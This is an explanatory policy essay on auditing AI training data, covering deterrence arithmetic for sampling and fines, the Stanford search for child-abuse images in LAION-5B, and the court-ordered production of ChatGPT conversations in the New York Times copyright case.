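Suppose a breach gains the developer *g*, and the developer pays a penalty *F* if the overseer detects it. With a detection probability of *p*, the developer can expect to end up with *g* − *pF*. If it cares only about money, it will comply when this is negative, which means when

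*p* > *g*/*F*

Suppose the developer in the example has an annual turnover of €10 billion, so the AI Office could fine it up to €300 million. If using pirated books would save it €10 million in licence fees, a detection probability of just over 3.3% would be enough to deter it.

A random sample may not come close to that. The table assumes the overseer examines 10,000 of the billion documents and recognises every bad one.

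| Bad documents in the corpus | Chance that the sample includes one | Largest gain that a €300 million fine would deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | €3,000 |
| 250 | 0.25% | €750,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | €29 million |
| 1 million | Over 99.99% | Almost €300 million |

A breach that takes only 250 documents and brings in €10 million would still be profitable. To deter it with the same sample, the fine would have to be €4 billion, or 40% of turnover. Without raising the fine, the overseer would have to examine about 136,000 documents, or 1.6 million if the breach brought in €100 million.

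Other ways of detecting a breach can help much more than a bigger sample. If there is a separate 20% chance that an employee will report the breach, the overall detection probability rises from 0.25% to 20.2%, and the fine deters breaches that would gain up to about €61 million.

Checking costs money, so an overseer that expects the developer to comply is tempted to skip the check, and a developer that foresees this is tempted to cheat. In the game's equilibrium, the overseer checks at random and the developer sometimes cheats. The overseer does better if it can commit to a rate of checking that keeps *p* slightly above *g*/*F*, because the developer then has no reason to cheat.

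Fines can deter only deliberate breaches. If a developer includes a hazardous document without knowing it, the overseer has to rely on finding the document.

### What should send the overseer back?

Some events justify inspecting individual items even if the overseer normally examines only procedures. These events also indicate where to look, so the overseer rarely needs to search everything with equal care.

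| What happened | Which items to examine |
|---|---|
| A seeded test failed, and 20 of 300 planted documents got through the filter | Documents that resemble those 20, anywhere in the corpus |
| An engineer reported that a folder of textbooks had skipped the filter | Everything in that folder |
| The finished model helped someone with a dangerous procedure | Documents about that procedure |
| The filter's log covers 990 million documents, but the dataset contains a billion | The ten million that aren't in the log |
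| A novelist found that the model could continue passages from her book | Documents that share passages with the book |

An incident is the hardest of these cases to follow up. If a model describes a dangerous procedure and the overseer finds no document about it in the declared training data, the model may have pieced the procedure together from ordinary textbooks, or it may have learned it from a dataset that the developer never declared.

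The people affected can't always make a claim themselves. Human Rights Watch reports in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected* (2024) that it found personal photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. The children had no obvious way to know their photos were included. LAION (2024), the German non-profit behind the dataset, reports that it removed all 399 links Human Rights Watch sent, though it could confirm private information in only some of them.

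### Who may look, and how much do they see?

Who should inspect the items depends on what they contain. Material on hazardous biology needs a few cleared specialists, while a copyright expert bound to confidentiality could compare a novel with the training data. In many countries, hardly anyone outside the police and a few authorised organisations may legally look at images of child sexual abuse.

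The overseer can also limit what those readers see. The readers could work in a clean room, like those companies use before a merger, and take away only their notes. The developer may check the notes for trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to edit the conclusions.

Redaction removes details such as names and phone numbers before anyone reads the items. It works well for forms but less well for letters, because a patient who describes her rare disease, job and village may be easy to identify even without her name.

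An overseer can often check for specific content without getting a copy of the training data. For example, it can send the developer the text of a novel and ask for any matching passages, so it never sees the other documents. But this finds only what somebody thought to ask about, and the developer could run a poor search, or none. To detect a bad search, the overseer can mix in passages from documents that it already knows are in the data. If the search misses those, a report of no matches for the novel is weak evidence that the novel is absent.

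### Fingerprints of abuse images in LAION-5B

Software can run a query against every item in a dataset without a person reading any of them. The best-known example is the search for child sexual abuse images. Child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of images that their analysts have identified, and a program looks for the same fingerprints in the dataset.

An exact fingerprint of an image changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. A perceptual fingerprint, such as one produced by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays almost the same if someone resizes or compresses the image, so it can also match altered copies.

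Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, used both kinds to search LAION-5B, which contains more than 5.8 billion links to images with captions. Developers had trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it. Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the search to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. It began with a tip from an outside party who suspected there was illegal material in the dataset but hadn't got anyone to act. None of the images in the tip matched a known abuse image, but the researchers went on looking:

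1. They selected the links most likely to lead to abuse images, using the captions and the "unsafe" scores that LAION had supplied with the dataset.
2. They submitted these links to PhotoDNA, which fetched the images and checked them, so the researchers never had to download or view them.
3. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff could legally look at them and discard false alarms.
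4. They searched the dataset for images similar to the confirmed ones, which gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check.
5. They ran a classifier on images that matched nothing and sent the most suspicious to the Canadian centre.
6. They compared exact fingerprints in the dataset with a US database of known abuse images.

The search found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported. Choosing where to look made the search practical. A random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,008. PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second by default, so checking that many would have taken 40 days, and checking the whole dataset 37 years.

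The dataset's documentation discussed safety but hadn't revealed any of this. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes its tags for inappropriate content and asks users to report anything the tags missed. It also calls a thorough investigation of such large datasets infeasible in a single publication. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION had relied on its own software and a list of keywords. One keyword was "underaged", a legal concept that an image model doesn't really recognise and a word that people who post such images avoid. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. Others had suspected a problem, but the law didn't allow them to look for proof.

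LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. It compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with others from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. No one at LAION had to view the images. LAION could also check images that had since disappeared from the web, because it had computed fingerprints of the originals in early 2023 to protect against data poisoning.

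If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone with an old copy could have identified those links by comparing it with the new one. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million links with high "unsafe" scores and suspicious captions, which hid the illegal ones among them.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, since many of those links were probably dead. The limit doesn't cover abuse images that its partners didn't know about. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out in an audit of another image dataset that matching against lists of known images can't show whether a dataset contains unlisted ones. LAION also used exact fingerprints, so it could have missed resized copies of listed images. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what the Stanford search had found.

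Cleaning the dataset didn't change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel considered those models the source of most of the harm.

A company can keep child sexual abuse material out of training by screening its data first. In 2025 Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of items from its AI training data to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. All of them matched known abuse material, according to Stanford CIS, an internet policy centre at Stanford's law school. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Amazon removed the material before training but gave no information about its source, which could make it harder for police to find victims and perpetrators. Amazon said it had warned the centre in 2024 that its reports wouldn't contain enough information to act on, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon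 discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Amazon found the images by screening every item, but nobody could do much more than delete them without a record of where each one came from.

The example developer could use the same approach to look for known pirated books. It would help much less with hazardous biology, because nobody has a comparable list of known documents, and a person can reword instructions until no fingerprint matches.

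### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Courts sometimes order item-level work that regulators avoid. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and a federal court in New York later combined the case with lawsuits by other newspapers and authors. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work, so they asked for users' conversations as well as training data.

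OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and must unpack them to search them, so the two sides agreed to use a sample but disagreed about its size. According to a filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, and The Decoder reports that it cited the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered that number statistically valid. The Times argued that it needed more to show changes over time. The publishers eventually accepted 20 million but kept the right to ask for more, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

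Both sides were partly right. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were relevant to their claims. At the lower figure, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 relevant conversations, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 14%. A sample of 120 million would narrow that to about 6%. But if the 200 were spread over two years, there would be only about eight a month, too few to show a trend reliably.

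In October 2025, the publishers asked for the whole sample. OpenAI wanted to use search terms and text matching to find the relevant conversations and hand over only those. For the rest, it suggested using classifiers to describe how people used ChatGPT without revealing what they had written. It argued that the users weren't part of the lawsuit and had no chance to object. Its software would remove names and contact details, but a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status could still be private. OpenAI also pointed out that the court had protected the Times's chat logs from disclosure.

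Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the court found that even conversations without any of the publishers' text mattered, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers. A search for copied passages would miss these conversations. The court considered users' privacy adequately protected because the sample was limited to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and an order restricted what the parties may do with the evidence.

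OpenAI's objection seems strong on redaction but weaker on searching, because a neutral expert with access to the full sample might have answered the question about competition without giving the conversations to the other side.

The sample didn't settle the matter, and in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* says they accuse it of deleting conversations and of concealing for two years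 that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their work. If the accusation is true, it shows the danger of letting a developer decide which searches are possible.

In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000. Chance alone could have put the count anywhere from about 15 to 36, so the rate is clearly low. But OpenAI has kept tens of billions of conversations, and at the same rate 20 billion would contain about 24,000 cases. The rate could also be higher in conversations from before the filter.

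The court hadn't yet decided whether the training was fair use when *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) described the case on 2 November. Stein's ruling had come 20 months after the publishers first requested conversations. A large newspaper can wait that long, but a novelist probably can't unless she benefits from somebody else's lawsuit, as the authors on the searchable list in the Anthropic settlement did.

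### Does a power to look defeat the purpose of not looking?

Some people will object that an overseer can't respect privacy and trade secrets while reserving the right to open the files. The ChatGPT case supports this objection. In mid-2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep even the conversations that users had deleted, so that they could still be inspected. OpenAI warned that this made a data breach more dangerous. The number of conversations it had to produce then grew from 20 million to 108 million. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complains that nobody asked or even notified the users.

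The reply is that procedures aren't credible unless the overseer has the power to inspect individual items. If the developer knows that nobody will ever open its files, it can be caught only through a leak or luck, and even a very large fine may not deter it from publishing a false summary. The random re-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggest that the overseer doesn't have to use this power often.

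This reply is convincing for training data, which mostly comes from the public web and which a developer can store securely, but less so for private conversations, where just keeping them puts people at risk. For those, an overseer could have the developer save a small random sample for a fixed period and delete the rest as usual.

For either kind of item, the overseer can reduce the objection by publishing in advance what will trigger a search, having someone independent approve each search, and reporting how often it searches. It should also make a few searches at random. Otherwise, a developer could be sure of avoiding a search by keeping its records consistent and its employees quiet. The AI Office can already demand any information it needs to assess compliance, so it could adopt rules like these without a new law.
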